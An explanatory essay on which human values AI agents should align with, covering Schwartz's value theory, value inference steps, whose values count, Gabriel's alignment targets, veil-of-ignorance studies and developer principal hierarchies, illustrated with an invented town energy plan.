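# Finding out which human values an AI agent should align with

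## Values, value preferences and the steps for finding them

Value alignment is the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. The technical part is getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intend, but the designers first need to know what the people concerned value, and how much.

A municipality might want an AI agent (a program that can weigh options and recommend or carry out actions) to advise it on energy policy. Some residents care most about what they will pay. Others would pay more to keep turbines off the horizon, and still others mainly want to decide for themselves how they heat their homes and what goes on their roofs. Nearly all residents care about all three to some degree, but they rank them differently, and a plan that suits one ranking may suit another badly. The agent needs to know these rankings, which nobody has written down.

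### Values, preferences, norms and value systems

A value is an abstract aim, such as safety or self-determination, that a person treats as a reason for choosing and judging. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's five-part definition: a value is a belief, concerns desirable end states or ways of behaving, holds across situations, guides how people choose and evaluate, and is ranked by importance among the person's other values. Under this definition, security is a value, but thirst and a liking for blue ties are not.

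Valuing also differs from desiring. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) point out that a person can value a colleague's leadership without wanting to lead. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something includes giving it weight in deliberation. For example, someone who values privacy will treat a proposal's effect on privacy as a reason to support or oppose it.

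A preference ranks one thing above another. The things may be options (rooftop panels over a wind farm) or values (landscape over low cost), and the two are easy to confuse. *Value preferences* always means the second kind, the relative importance a person gives to the values on a list. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers from a literature search that ran to November 2023 and found authors using values, goals and preferences interchangeably as the target of alignment. They suggest separating the three by level: values are the most general, people form goals from them in a particular context, and preferences rank options, outcomes and sometimes the goals and values themselves.

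A norm is a rule about what people or programs may, must or must not do in a given setting. According to Schwartz (2022), values are more general than norms and attitudes, which usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations. For example, "No turbine within 500 metres of a house" is a norm. It may be based on concern for quiet and for the landscape, but a resident could share both concerns and still think 500 metres is the wrong distance.

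A value system is a set of values together with one person's or group's ranking or weighting of them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a second ingredient that they call the grounding, a function that measures how well each option serves each value. They join the two by a weighted sum. For a single choice, a person's overall score for option *x* is

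*w*₁*g*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*g*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ(*x*),

where *g*ᵢ(*x*) is how well *x* serves value *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight the person gives that value.

Some invented numbers show why both the weights and the scores matter. Suppose a wind farm scores 0.9 on low cost and 0.2 on landscape, while rooftop panels score 0.5 and 0.7. A resident who weights cost at 0.8 and landscape at 0.2 gives the wind farm 0.76 and the panels 0.54, so she picks the wind farm. Her neighbour weights cost at 0.3 and landscape at 0.7. He gives the wind farm 0.41 and the panels 0.64, so he picks the panels. A third resident has the same weights as the neighbour but likes the look of turbines and scores the wind farm 0.9 on landscape. This raises its total to 0.90, so he picks the wind farm even though he shares the neighbour's priorities.

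Communities also ground the same value differently. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, describe an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A group of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody asks for help without ever offering it. That meaning didn't suit a community supporting older people, where the older members mostly ask for help, so fairness there came to mean dividing the work evenly among the helpers. A questionnaire that only asked people to tick the values they hold would have missed this difference, since both groups would have ticked "fairness".

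Installing solar panels is another choice that can reflect different values. A household may do it for the sake of sustainability or to save money. Liscio and colleagues observe that it may also have both reasons or neither; perhaps the owners want to depend less on the energy company. The motive matters to the municipality when circumstances change, because a household that wanted to save money may lose interest when the subsidy ends, while one that cared about emissions may not. Choices alone rarely reveal these motives, which is the main reason for also asking people to explain them.

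### Schwartz's circle of values

The categorisation of values in Schwartz's theory is probably the most widespread in language technology, according to *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023). Schwartz defined basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. He argued that they are likely to be universal because they respond to requirements every society faces: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of groups.

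Schwartz's original theory, published in 1992, arranges ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a wedge), benevolence, and universalism. Neighbouring values have related motives, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, defying an authority expresses both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. Two broad oppositions organise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (power, achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Schwartz adds that people do pursue opposed values, but through different acts at different times. He also holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions until two of them conflict, which is a problem for anyone who plans to find out people's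 values by asking.

The number of values on the circle is a matter of convenience. Schwartz compared the circle to the continuum of colours and from the start called his own division of it arbitrary. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into 19 values. They split security, for example, into personal security and societal security. This split is useful because, in an earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has negative consequences, but concern for personal security did not. A researcher who measured only "security" would have missed this difference. The 19 values also include two that the ten had not named separately, humility and face (keeping up one's public image).

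Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries. Their analyses distinguished all 19 and largely supported the predicted order around the circle. They used convenience samples, and nearly two thirds of the respondents were university students. They were unsure where concern for nature belongs on the circle, and they warned that the distances around it may not be equal, so values drawn exactly opposite each other need not conflict most sharply. An agent's designers can use the circle to form hypotheses about which values will conflict, but its angles are not a sound basis for computing trade-offs.

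Kiesel and colleagues, who are computational linguists, created the version with 20 categories. They compared Schwartz's 19 values with three other widely used lists and a sample of real arguments, and added "universalism: objectivity", which covers being logical and having an objective view. They also divided the 20 categories into 54 more specific values. Later datasets adopted this scheme. *Steering Geometry* (2026), a study of values inside language models, attributes all 20 categories to Schwartz's refined theory, although the ten-country test covered only 19.

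Two of the town's three concerns each fit one value in the scheme. Control over one's home belongs under "self-direction: action", and landscape under "universalism: nature", where Kiesel and colleagues list having a world of beauty. Low cost could fall under power, which includes "have wealth", or personal security, which includes "have no debts". A resident hoping to profit from cheap electricity and one afraid of the next bill would both ask for low cost, but because of different values. Such difficulties have led some researchers to prefer context-specific values, defined for one kind of decision, over general values like Schwartz's.

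### Identification, estimation and aggregation

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of finding out people's values into three steps. The paper is a proposal without experiments, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still use these steps to organise the literature in 2026.

The process starts with behavioural data, meaning what people do and how they justify it. According to the paper, asking people directly about their values often brings incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match their conduct. *Value identification* uses the data to list the values relevant to the decision. *Value estimation* returns to the data to work out how each person prioritises the listed values, which gives one value system per person. *Value aggregation* combines those individual systems into one or more for the group. For the energy plan,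 the first step might yield low cost, landscape and control over one's home, the second a ranking of the three for each resident who took part, and the third a ranking that the council could treat as the town's.

If residents fall into distinct camps, a single ranking may represent none of them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) therefore describes a society by a shared grounding, several value systems, and a function that assigns each person to one of those systems. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same definition more formally. The shared grounding is a strong assumption in a town where neighbours disagree about whether a turbine spoils the view.

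Mistakes in each step carry over to the next, and the worst of these is an incomplete list of values. Suppose the list for the energy plan includes low cost and landscape but omits control over one's home. A resident writes that she does not want a heating company deciding what stands in her cellar. If the labelling software assigns her comment one of the two listed values, the record will wrongly show that she was concerned about cost or landscape. If it assigns neither, the record will show that she gave no reason. Estimation then produces a ranking of the two values for her, aggregation combines it with everyone else's, and the council cannot tell from the result that a value is missing. Adding participants does not solve the problem. Random errors in reading individual comments tend to cancel out over a large population, but this error affects every resident's estimate.

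Liscio and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the influence of value identification on the later steps was largely unexplored. Studying the steps separately has not made that influence easier to explore. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for instance, start from value labels that someone has already identified, and say they know of no proposal that tackles the whole problem of learning values.

### Why people have to stay involved

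In the 2023 framework, self-reflection and deliberation accompany all three steps, partly because people's values are often implicit and hard to reason about, and many people can express them only when they face a concrete case. Priorities also shift with context. For example, someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. Software that only observes behaviour would therefore be trying to infer values that people have not yet worked out. So Liscio and colleagues want agents to help people reflect by asking why they made a particular choice, and want people to talk with others whose value systems differ from their own.

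Their example is a public consultation on COVID-19 rules in which the value system the software estimates for one participant, Amber, looks noticeably different from society's. Her agent considers three explanations. The list of values may leave out something she cares about, which means returning to the identification step. The software may have misinterpreted what she did or wrote, which is an estimation error. Or Amber may dispute that she differs from society at all, which casts doubt on the aggregation. The agent can show her the values it found in her arguments and ask, for example, why she upvoted a certain proposal. She may still differ from society afterwards, which is acceptable. If she and other participants find a fault, they can have the list extended or the aggregation rule changed, but Liscio and colleagues insist that such changes should not be fully automatic.

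The procedure's trigger can miss some values. Amber's agent starts looking because her result differs from the collective one, but a value missing from everyone's list may not cause a difference. A resident could rank cost and landscape exactly as the town does and still care most about something else. To find that value, someone has to ask open questions of people whose results look ordinary.

### From what people value to what the agent should do

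Value estimation answers the descriptive question of what particular people value and in what order. Liscio and colleagues (2024) place it within descriptive ethics, apart from theories such as utilitarianism and deontology, which prescribe how agents ought to behave. Knowing what people value does not settle the normative question of what the agent should recommend.

If 70 per cent of residents put low cost first, the agent still needs a further premise to conclude that it should recommend the cheapest plan, such as that a council ought to act on the ranking most residents hold. Someone could instead hold that no household should carry a far heavier burden than its neighbours, or that people who will live beside the turbines have a stronger claim than people who will only help pay for them. All three premises are consistent with the 70 per cent figure, but they can favour different plans.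 A value can also be widely held without being good. If the consultation accurately found a widespread wish to keep newcomers out of town, the agent would still need a reason to act on it.

Describing what people value is useful because most arguments from democracy or personal autonomy rely on a premise about it. But the descriptive work also involves normative choices, even before the agent recommends anything. The clearest example is aggregation. A council can choose the collective ranking closest to the majority, or the one that is as close as possible to the most dissatisfied resident's ranking. The two rules can produce different "values of the town" from the same individual rankings, and more data about how residents prioritize cost, landscape and control would not determine which rule is right.

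McKinlay and colleagues found comparatively little research on this normative side in the papers they reviewed, and most of it stayed at a high conceptual level. They repeat a warning that developers may assume a normative solution will follow once AI is technically capable enough. That seems unlikely, because a better estimator would describe the municipality's residents more accurately but would not settle what the municipality owes each of them, including those who were never asked.

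## Deciding whose values count

A consultation on the energy plan begins with a list of people to invite. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) says a person has *standing* when the process that sets an AI system's ethics includes her views. He borrows the term from law, where it means the right to bring a given case. A person without standing has no influence on the result, however carefully the researchers estimate everyone else's values.

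Suppose the municipality has 10,000 residents and 200 of them live near the proposed wind farm. Eighty per cent of these neighbours rank landscape first, as do 30 per cent of the other 9,800 residents. If the council counts only the neighbours, landscape has the largest share, at 80 per cent. If it counts everyone equally, 160 neighbours and 2,940 others put landscape first. That is 31 per cent of residents, which cannot be the largest share with three values on the list. If the council gives the two groups equal weight by averaging their percentages, landscape gets 55 per cent and again has the largest share.

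Averaging the groups gives each neighbour as much weight as 49 other residents, even though it sounds like a compromise. Landscape reaches half of the total once the neighbours hold 40 per cent of the weight, or about 33 votes each. Someone might defend the extra weight because the neighbours will hear the turbines at night, and someone else might object that the other 9,800 residents will pay most of the cost. All three results come from the same survey, so the dispute is only about how much each person's answer should count.

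### Six possible answers

If nobody else decides whose values count, the company that builds the agent does. This has some advantages. The company knows what the system can do and can refuse to support harmful uses, and courts and regulators know whom to hold responsible. The objection is that building a system gives nobody a special claim to decide how other people live. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2004 that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) suggests broadening the computing profession so that developers resemble the populations their systems affect. That would probably help developers notice more problems, but it would not give a company a mandate from the town, even if its staff matched the town's population exactly.

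For many tasks the obvious answer is the user. An assistant that runs someone's thermostat should follow that person's wishes, and it would be hard to trust with private business if it also answered to the neighbours. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator. But following a user's wishes can harm other people. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its occupants how fast to drive. The occupants benefit from speed, while the pollution mostly affects everyone else, and he cites a study in which the energy efficiency of such cars varied by 13 per cent with their programming. Users may also want things that harm themselves, or want others to fail, as the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). In the town, the user is a council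 officer, and hardly anyone would propose basing the energy plan on his personal values.

A third answer is everyone the system affects. One reason is the widely shared intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. A more practical reason is that affected people know things that designers don't. Mihalcea and colleagues give the example of software that helps child-welfare agencies decide where to place children. They warn that leaving caseworkers, foster families and foster youth out of its design can lead to decisions that endanger the young people and drive caseworkers to quit.

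This answer makes it hard to know where to stop. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) study people who influence AI systems and are affected by them but have no direct contract with one. Their examples include the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI threats to their jobs, and the volunteer moderators who closed more than 8,000 Reddit forums to the public in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms. They ask whether everyone is a stakeholder once a system faces the public, and do not claim to have an answer. They interviewed 12 people, three each from researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and included only those who had recently taken part in AI in one of these roles. The interviews therefore leave out the hardest group to reach, people who are affected by AI systems but have never helped make or oppose them.

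A political community, such as the town or the country, avoids some of this vagueness. It already has a register of voters, a way to remove the people in charge, and laws that everyone in it must obey. In a later essay, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems increasingly shape the basic institutions of society, so the standards of justice that citizens apply to those institutions apply to the systems too. The systems would have to meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights, and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. The scope of this argument is disputed. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports that some readers of John Rawls, the political philosopher whose ideas underlie it, apply his principles only to institutions with the force of law, which would exclude private companies. Borders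 also exclude people for poor reasons. For example, a village just outside the municipality would be left out even if it were closer to the turbines than most of the town.

Aligning with humanity as a whole would not exclude any living person based on where they live. Gabriel gives three reasons for wanting principles with global support: a community can endorse oppressive practices, decent communities with different moralities still come into conflict, and advanced AI may be as hard to divide up by country as the internet has been. These reasons are strong for a general-purpose model that people use everywhere, but weak for a decision about a wind farm. If all of humanity voted on the wind farm, the 200 neighbours would be about one in 40 million voters, and nearly all the others would have no stake in the matter.

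Even that headcount would omit those who cannot speak for themselves. Baum notes that about a quarter of the people now alive are under 15, and that future generations could vastly outnumber everyone living. He also considers animals. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and if they learn their values only from people, they may continue the present treatment of farm animals or make it worse. The argument for including all these groups is that a decision can harm them most, and they cannot object to it. The difficulty is that somebody else has to say what they want, which Baum calls measurement by proxy, and the proxy's own values affect the answer. Two people who each claim to speak for the town's grandchildren may disagree about the turbines, and the grandchildren cannot correct either of them. If future people, or copies of an AI system, each had one vote, they could also outvote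 everybody now alive.

How much each party's values should count depends mostly on who bears the consequences of the agent's actions. A user has a strong claim to decide how a thermostat behaves, but a weak claim to decide how a car behaves on a public road. It is also reasonable to combine claims, for instance by letting residents choose the plan within limits that protect outsiders and children, but someone has to set those limits.

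### Who decides who decides

The council can't avoid the choice by asking residents whom to include, because it would first have to decide which residents to ask. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Every vote requires a group of voters, and a vote on who belongs to that group requires another group. Baum calls it the question of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote", and notes that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Few people now doubt the result, but women had no say in the vote that decided it.

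The best-known proposal for drawing the boundary is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Frederick Whelan objected in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983) that somebody would first have to determine who is affected by each issue, and no democratic procedure is available for that earlier decision. Robert Goodin also objected, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), that who is affected depends on what the voters decide. The wind farm's neighbours, for example, form a group only because someone has proposed a site. At a different site there would be 200 different neighbours, and if the town chose rooftop panels there would be none. Goodin's remedy is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and he accepts that this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly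 everything.

Other critics deny that being affected by a decision is enough to give someone a say in it. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will matter greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Residents who want control over their own homes make a similar claim. A homeowner may think that her neighbours should have no vote on whether she installs solar panels, even if their dislike of the panels is sincere.

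A narrower rule, often called the all-subjected principle, gives a vote to the people a decision binds. This fits how towns already work, since residents must obey municipal rules and outsiders mostly do not have to. But people in the village outside the boundary get no vote, even though the noise affects them.

None of these principles produces a list that everybody must accept, but the council can calculate the result under several defensible lists. If low cost came first under all of them, the argument about standing would not matter for this decision. In the example, landscape's share ranges from 31 to 80 per cent depending on the list, so the council's choice of list settles the outcome, and the council should justify that choice to residents.

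### Three decisions that come before any vote

Voting is the most familiar method of *social choice*, which means turning individual views into a group decision. Baum's larger argument is that designers who want an AI system to learn its ethics from society must settle three things before using any such method: standing, measurement (how the process finds out each person's values) and aggregation.

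Baum illustrates the problem of measurement with an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI car could infer her values from her driving, which would indicate that she wants speed, or from a questionnaire, which would indicate that she wants to save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and each has some claim to finding her real view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses against present ones. The discount rates ranged from minus 6 per cent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Some of the spread came from asking about different goods, such as money and health, but much of it seems to have come from the choice of procedure.

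The way values are aggregated can unintentionally undo a decision about who has standing. Anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay, the chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, so in a sense all users had standing. But Tay updated its behaviour with each exchange, so people who wrote to it repeatedly had more influence than people who wrote once, and a small, persistent group taught it obscenities.

Baum argues that even a system capable of working out for itself whom to consult and how would need some initial way of doing so, which its designer would have supplied. He uses this against two reasons for preferring social choice. The first is that it lets designers abstain from ethics. Here the argument seems decisive, because designers make ethical decisions whichever way they build the system. The second is that it stops designers imposing their views on everyone else. The argument only weakens this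 reason, because a designer who decides which residents vote still imposes something, but much less than one who picks the energy plan. Baum himself accepts that social choice can reduce how much designers impose.

Once people know the rules, they can also try to change the values being counted. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how interested parties could shift a society's values to bias the systems that follow them. According to the summary by GCRI, the institute where Baum works, they could even try to change who makes up the society, through fertility policy or, at the extreme, genocide. In a milder version, a wind farm developer could pay for an advertising campaign just before a town's consultation. Baum argues that telling acceptable persuasion from manipulation again takes an ethical judgement that the consultation cannot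 supply.

### What an agent could follow

Deciding whose values count does not settle what the agent should take from those people. Gabriel's 2020 paper distinguishes six possibilities and, for simplicity, mostly discusses one person with one agent. The table applies them to an invented example in which the owner of a home energy agent types "cut my bill".

| The agent follows her… | What it does | Gabriel's main objection |
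|---|---|---|
| instructions | switches the heating off | Literal obedience can produce what nobody wanted |
| expressed intentions | cuts waste and keeps the house comfortable | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| revealed preferences | continues the pattern of her past choices, patio heater included | People make bad choices, and get used to having little |
| informed preferences | does what she would want if she understood the tariffs | A well-informed person can still want to do harm |
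| interests | keeps her bedroom warm enough for her health, though she would rather save | What is good for her may wrong somebody else |
| values | also avoids the hours when her demand would strain the grid for others | Someone has to choose which values, and for whom |

Estimating people's values from their behaviour, or revealed preferences, can understate what matters to those who have had few opportunities. Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, notes that such people may reconcile themselves to deprivation and come to want less. A tenant who has always lived in a cold flat may never turn the heating up, and an agent that learns from her thermostat will conclude that warmth matters little to her. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient basis for alignment.

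In the last row, Gabriel uses "values" to mean what the agent morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it, which is a stronger meaning than a ranking of aims. He favours this option, partly because moral principles can combine the other options. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else, which leaves room for instructions and preferences within that limit. Principles can also cover justice, people not yet born, and the natural world. But this option raises the question of standing again, since the principles might be those of one person, one society or the whole world. Even if a system learns morality from human behaviour, someone has to choose which humans it learns from and decide whether to include people whose conduct is plainly wrong.

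### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel argues that designers should look for a *fair* way to choose principles, one that people with different moralities could accept, rather than try to find the correct moral theory and build it in. First, he doubts that any current theory captures the whole truth about morality, since each of the main candidates gives strongly counterintuitive answers in some known cases or leaves too much open. Second, even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning. Reasonable people would still disagree, as Rawls argued they always will in a free society, and a powerful system built on the theory would impose it on them.

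Gabriel considers three ways to choose principles for AI. The first looks for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are his leading example, because one person may support them on religious grounds and another as a contract between state and citizen. Rights against violence have wide support but give little guidance about which goals to pursue. A right to bodily safety, for example, doesn't help an agent choose between turbines and panels. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also looks at published codes of AI ethics. A 2019 analysis of 84 codes found convergence on five principles, including transparency, privacy and fairness, but deep disagreement about what they meant. It also found few contributions from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel judges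 that talk of a global consensus might be premature.

In Rawls's *veil of ignorance* thought experiment, people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs, so they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want AI systems to be safe and to rule out uses that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want to keep opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose.

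The third way is social choice, and within it Gabriel prefers voting and public discussion to having a system continuously add up people's preferences. A vote shows that people did accept a principle, while a thought experiment like the veil may show only that they would have reason to. Gabriel thinks AI systems that make decisions on a national or international scale may need people's actual endorsement. He concedes that questions about who votes and how could start the regress again.

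All three ways start from the premise that people are free and equal, which is itself a moral view. Someone who believes that God has settled how people should live may not see why a fair procedure should overrule the right answer. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* points out that choosing any procedure brings in normative beliefs of its own. So Gabriel's approach isn't neutral, but it has the advantage of requiring people to agree on much less than a complete morality. He also grants that whole societies have accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

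### Experiments with the veil of ignorance

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, turned the thought experiment into five studies with 2,508 participants in total. They registered the protocols for two of the studies in advance. Participants' choices affected how much they earned.

Google DeepMind (2023) describes an experiment in which participants harvested trees in an online game, in groups of four. Players with dense fields could gather much more than players with sparse fields for the same effort. Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. The assistant would either raise the group's total harvest, mainly by working in the dense fields, or help the players who were worst off. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others chose behind a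 veil of ignorance, without knowing their field.

Participants behind the veil more often chose the principle that favoured the worst-off. Participants could then reconsider once they knew their position. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice, even when changing it would have benefited them. The pattern appeared both when participants read a description of the situation and when they played the game.

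Caution might explain these choices, since a person who doesn't know which field she will get may want the assistant to help the worst-off simply because she fears being one of them. Weidinger and colleagues tested for this and found that neither attitudes to risk nor political orientation adequately explained the choices. Participants behind the veil were also more likely to mention fairness, without prompting, when explaining their choices. This makes the result more relevant to choosing principles, though people's explanations of their own choices are not always accurate.

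The studies covered one kind of decision, the distribution of help in a harvesting game. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said they would like to see other applications of AI and a wider range of regions and cultures studied, and that how to run fair and inclusive processes remains an open question. Other work suggests that the veil does not always lead people towards the same principle. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias in resource allocation during the COVID-19 crisis* reports two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, on which patients should get a scarce ventilator. When asked to decide as if they did not know whether they themselves were young or old, participants became more likely to favour saving the younger patient, who has more years of life to gain. That looks more like maximising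 total years of life than helping whoever is worst off, unless one counts a person who would die young as the worst off.

The veil also doesn't settle who has standing, because somebody has to decide beforehand which positions it covers. The experimenters had already decided that each group consisted of four players with equal claims. In the town, a person behind a veil that covers only residents has a 2 per cent chance of turning out to be a neighbour of the wind farm. If she might also be a villager across the boundary, or a child born in ten years' time, she has more positions to consider and may choose differently.

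### Roles, and alignment for whom

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should be aligned with the normative standards that suit its social role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity at large. The relevant stakeholders would negotiate those standards.

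A good accountant needs to serve her client within rules that protect tax authorities, creditors and others, but she does not need to share the client's ranking of values, or an average of everybody's. On this view, an agent that advises a tenant on her heating and an agent that advises the council on the energy plan should follow different standards, even if they run on the same model. The tenant's agent may take her side, while the council's agent should tell the council who would lose under each plan, without taking any one resident's side.

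This approach has an advantage over looking for one set of values to fit every use, because many systems can serve people with different aims, and people only have to agree about a job, which is often easier than agreeing about how to live. Someone must still decide which stakeholders are relevant to the negotiation, so the boundary problem remains. A standard for the council's adviser also doesn't determine how much weight landscape should get against cost, so the council still needs to find out what residents value. Roles work best where people already know what good conduct looks like, and some uses of AI are too new for that.

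In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) questions whether alignment means anything until we say whom a system is aligned with. He borrows the idea of a *principal* from economics, where it means the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The same system can be well aligned with one principal and badly aligned with another. He sorts principals into two groups that often overlap. "Shareholders" are everyone involved in making, deploying, regulating, using or profiting from a system, and "stakeholders" are everyone it affects. He expects the most consequential failures to occur where the affected people are not among those who build or run the system.

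From this he argues that "the values of humanity" cannot serve as a target. As the set of principals grows, its members have fewer preferences in common. If the set includes all of humanity, no specific shared preferences remain, because people value conflicting things. Only abstractions such as justice, fairness and welfare could apply to everyone, and these are too coarse to determine what a system should do.

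The argument works against the view that human values are the ones everybody shares. It is weaker against the view that conflicting values can be combined by a rule, because a combined ranking doesn't require unanimity. The town can rank low cost, landscape and control even though no two residents agree on the whole ranking. But the ranking depends on who took part and on the rule that combined their values, as the wind farm figures showed, so calling it simply the values of the town would be misleading. LaCroix can therefore still demand that anyone who claims an AI is aligned name the principals it is aligned with.

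LaCroix also proposes that alignment becomes harder as systems grow more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold's aim is narrow and easy to state formally, and few people's values bear directly on it. He presents this as a structural claim that some patterns in the field make plausible, and he does not measure it.

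He argues that agreeing on a fair procedure, as Gabriel and others propose, can reduce conflict over who has authority but cannot make the system's formal objective match what people agreed on, or let residents inspect how the system works. He also doubts that real institutions' procedures can be entirely fair, since some participants have more power, expertise and information than others. He therefore wants institutions that let affected people contest and correct a system after it is in use. In the town's case, people in the village across the boundary would be able to complain about the agent's advice even if the council had never invited them to the consultation.

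### What two developers have published

Companies have had to take a position while this argument goes on. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, set out a chain of command. OpenAI's fundamental rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Defaults that developers and users may change rank below all of these. In 2025, OpenAI asked members of the public about some of the defaults, but decided itself what to adopt.

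The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar order but different reasoning. It lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build on the model, and users. Under the constitution, Claude should give weight to principals' instructions and consider other people's interests and well-being too, without taking instructions from them. Where feasible, it should also act in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept. This resembles Gabriel's search for fair principles, although Anthropic wrote the constitution and can revise it.

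Both documents combine several of the six answers. The developer sets the outer limits, customers and users direct the work within them, and affected people are protected but have no say. If the municipality built its energy adviser on either company's model, the council would be the business customer, with broad freedom to tell the agent whose priorities to follow. Most residents would have no direct influence on the agent. The council would still have to decide whether to ask the 200 neighbours, all 10,000 residents, or the village next door as well, and then find out what they think.

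## Collecting people's choices and reasons

Once the council knows whom to ask, it has to choose how to ask them. It could invite a few residents for an afternoon and learn a lot about each, but a handful of people can't represent a town. Thousands could fill in an online form, though it would mostly collect answers to questions its designers thought of. Methods also differ in whether they make people choose between things they want, and whether they record people's reasons for their choices.

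### Workshops and interviews

Workshops are most useful for values that people act on but can't easily state in advance. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops at a Nordic online encyclopedia that was developing a chatbot to answer questions using its articles. Editors can't check answers that a model writes on demand, so the developers needed the editors' standards in a form they could build into the system.

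In the first workshop, in late 2025, the researchers asked four senior editors for criticisms and wishes. The editors wanted reliable sources and a style that suited younger readers, but nobody could turn this into instructions for the software. Before the second workshop, in spring 2026, four editors each chose three of 20 real exchanges with a prototype and corrected them. In the session they explained their corrections, and the group turned the explanations into a list of values and rules. The researchers then showed them four answers designed to provoke a reaction, including one in the style of a social media post with emojis. The editors had to justify each further correction by something on the list, or change the list.

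The provocations led the editors to state rules they had not put into words before, even though tone had come up in the first workshop. For example, the chatbot should not address readers directly or guess what they already know. The final standard had five values, such as "Do not talk down to the reader", and twelve rules. The developers then replaced the chatty answers with impersonal ones that open with a summary. Three editors attended both workshops, so the standard came from five people.

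In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers who used language models in their work to keep a diary of model answers that didn't fit the situation. Each participant received the diary form two weeks before attending one of four workshops of about three hours. In the workshops, participants discussed what had happened, then why it mattered, and then which value was at stake. The organisers gave them no list of values, to avoid influencing their answers. One participant had asked a model for advice on handling distress among interviewees. The participant found it ethically troubling that the model suggested leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis would conflict with the study's approach.

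Some participants in a study by Arzberger and colleagues thought the right response to a bad fit was to stop using the model for that task. People cannot express this view in a survey that only lets them rank a model's answers. Participants also named values tied to their profession, such as research integrity, alongside personal ones such as sustainability. The team recruited participants through its own academic networks, so the results don't show how common these views are among researchers.

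Interviews can reach people who would not speak up in a group. Ajmani and colleagues paid their 12 interviewees $25 each for about an hour, and the interviewers repeated answers back to check their understanding. At the same rate, interviewing all 10,000 residents of the invented town would cost $250,000 in payments and take about 10,000 hours of interviewers' time.

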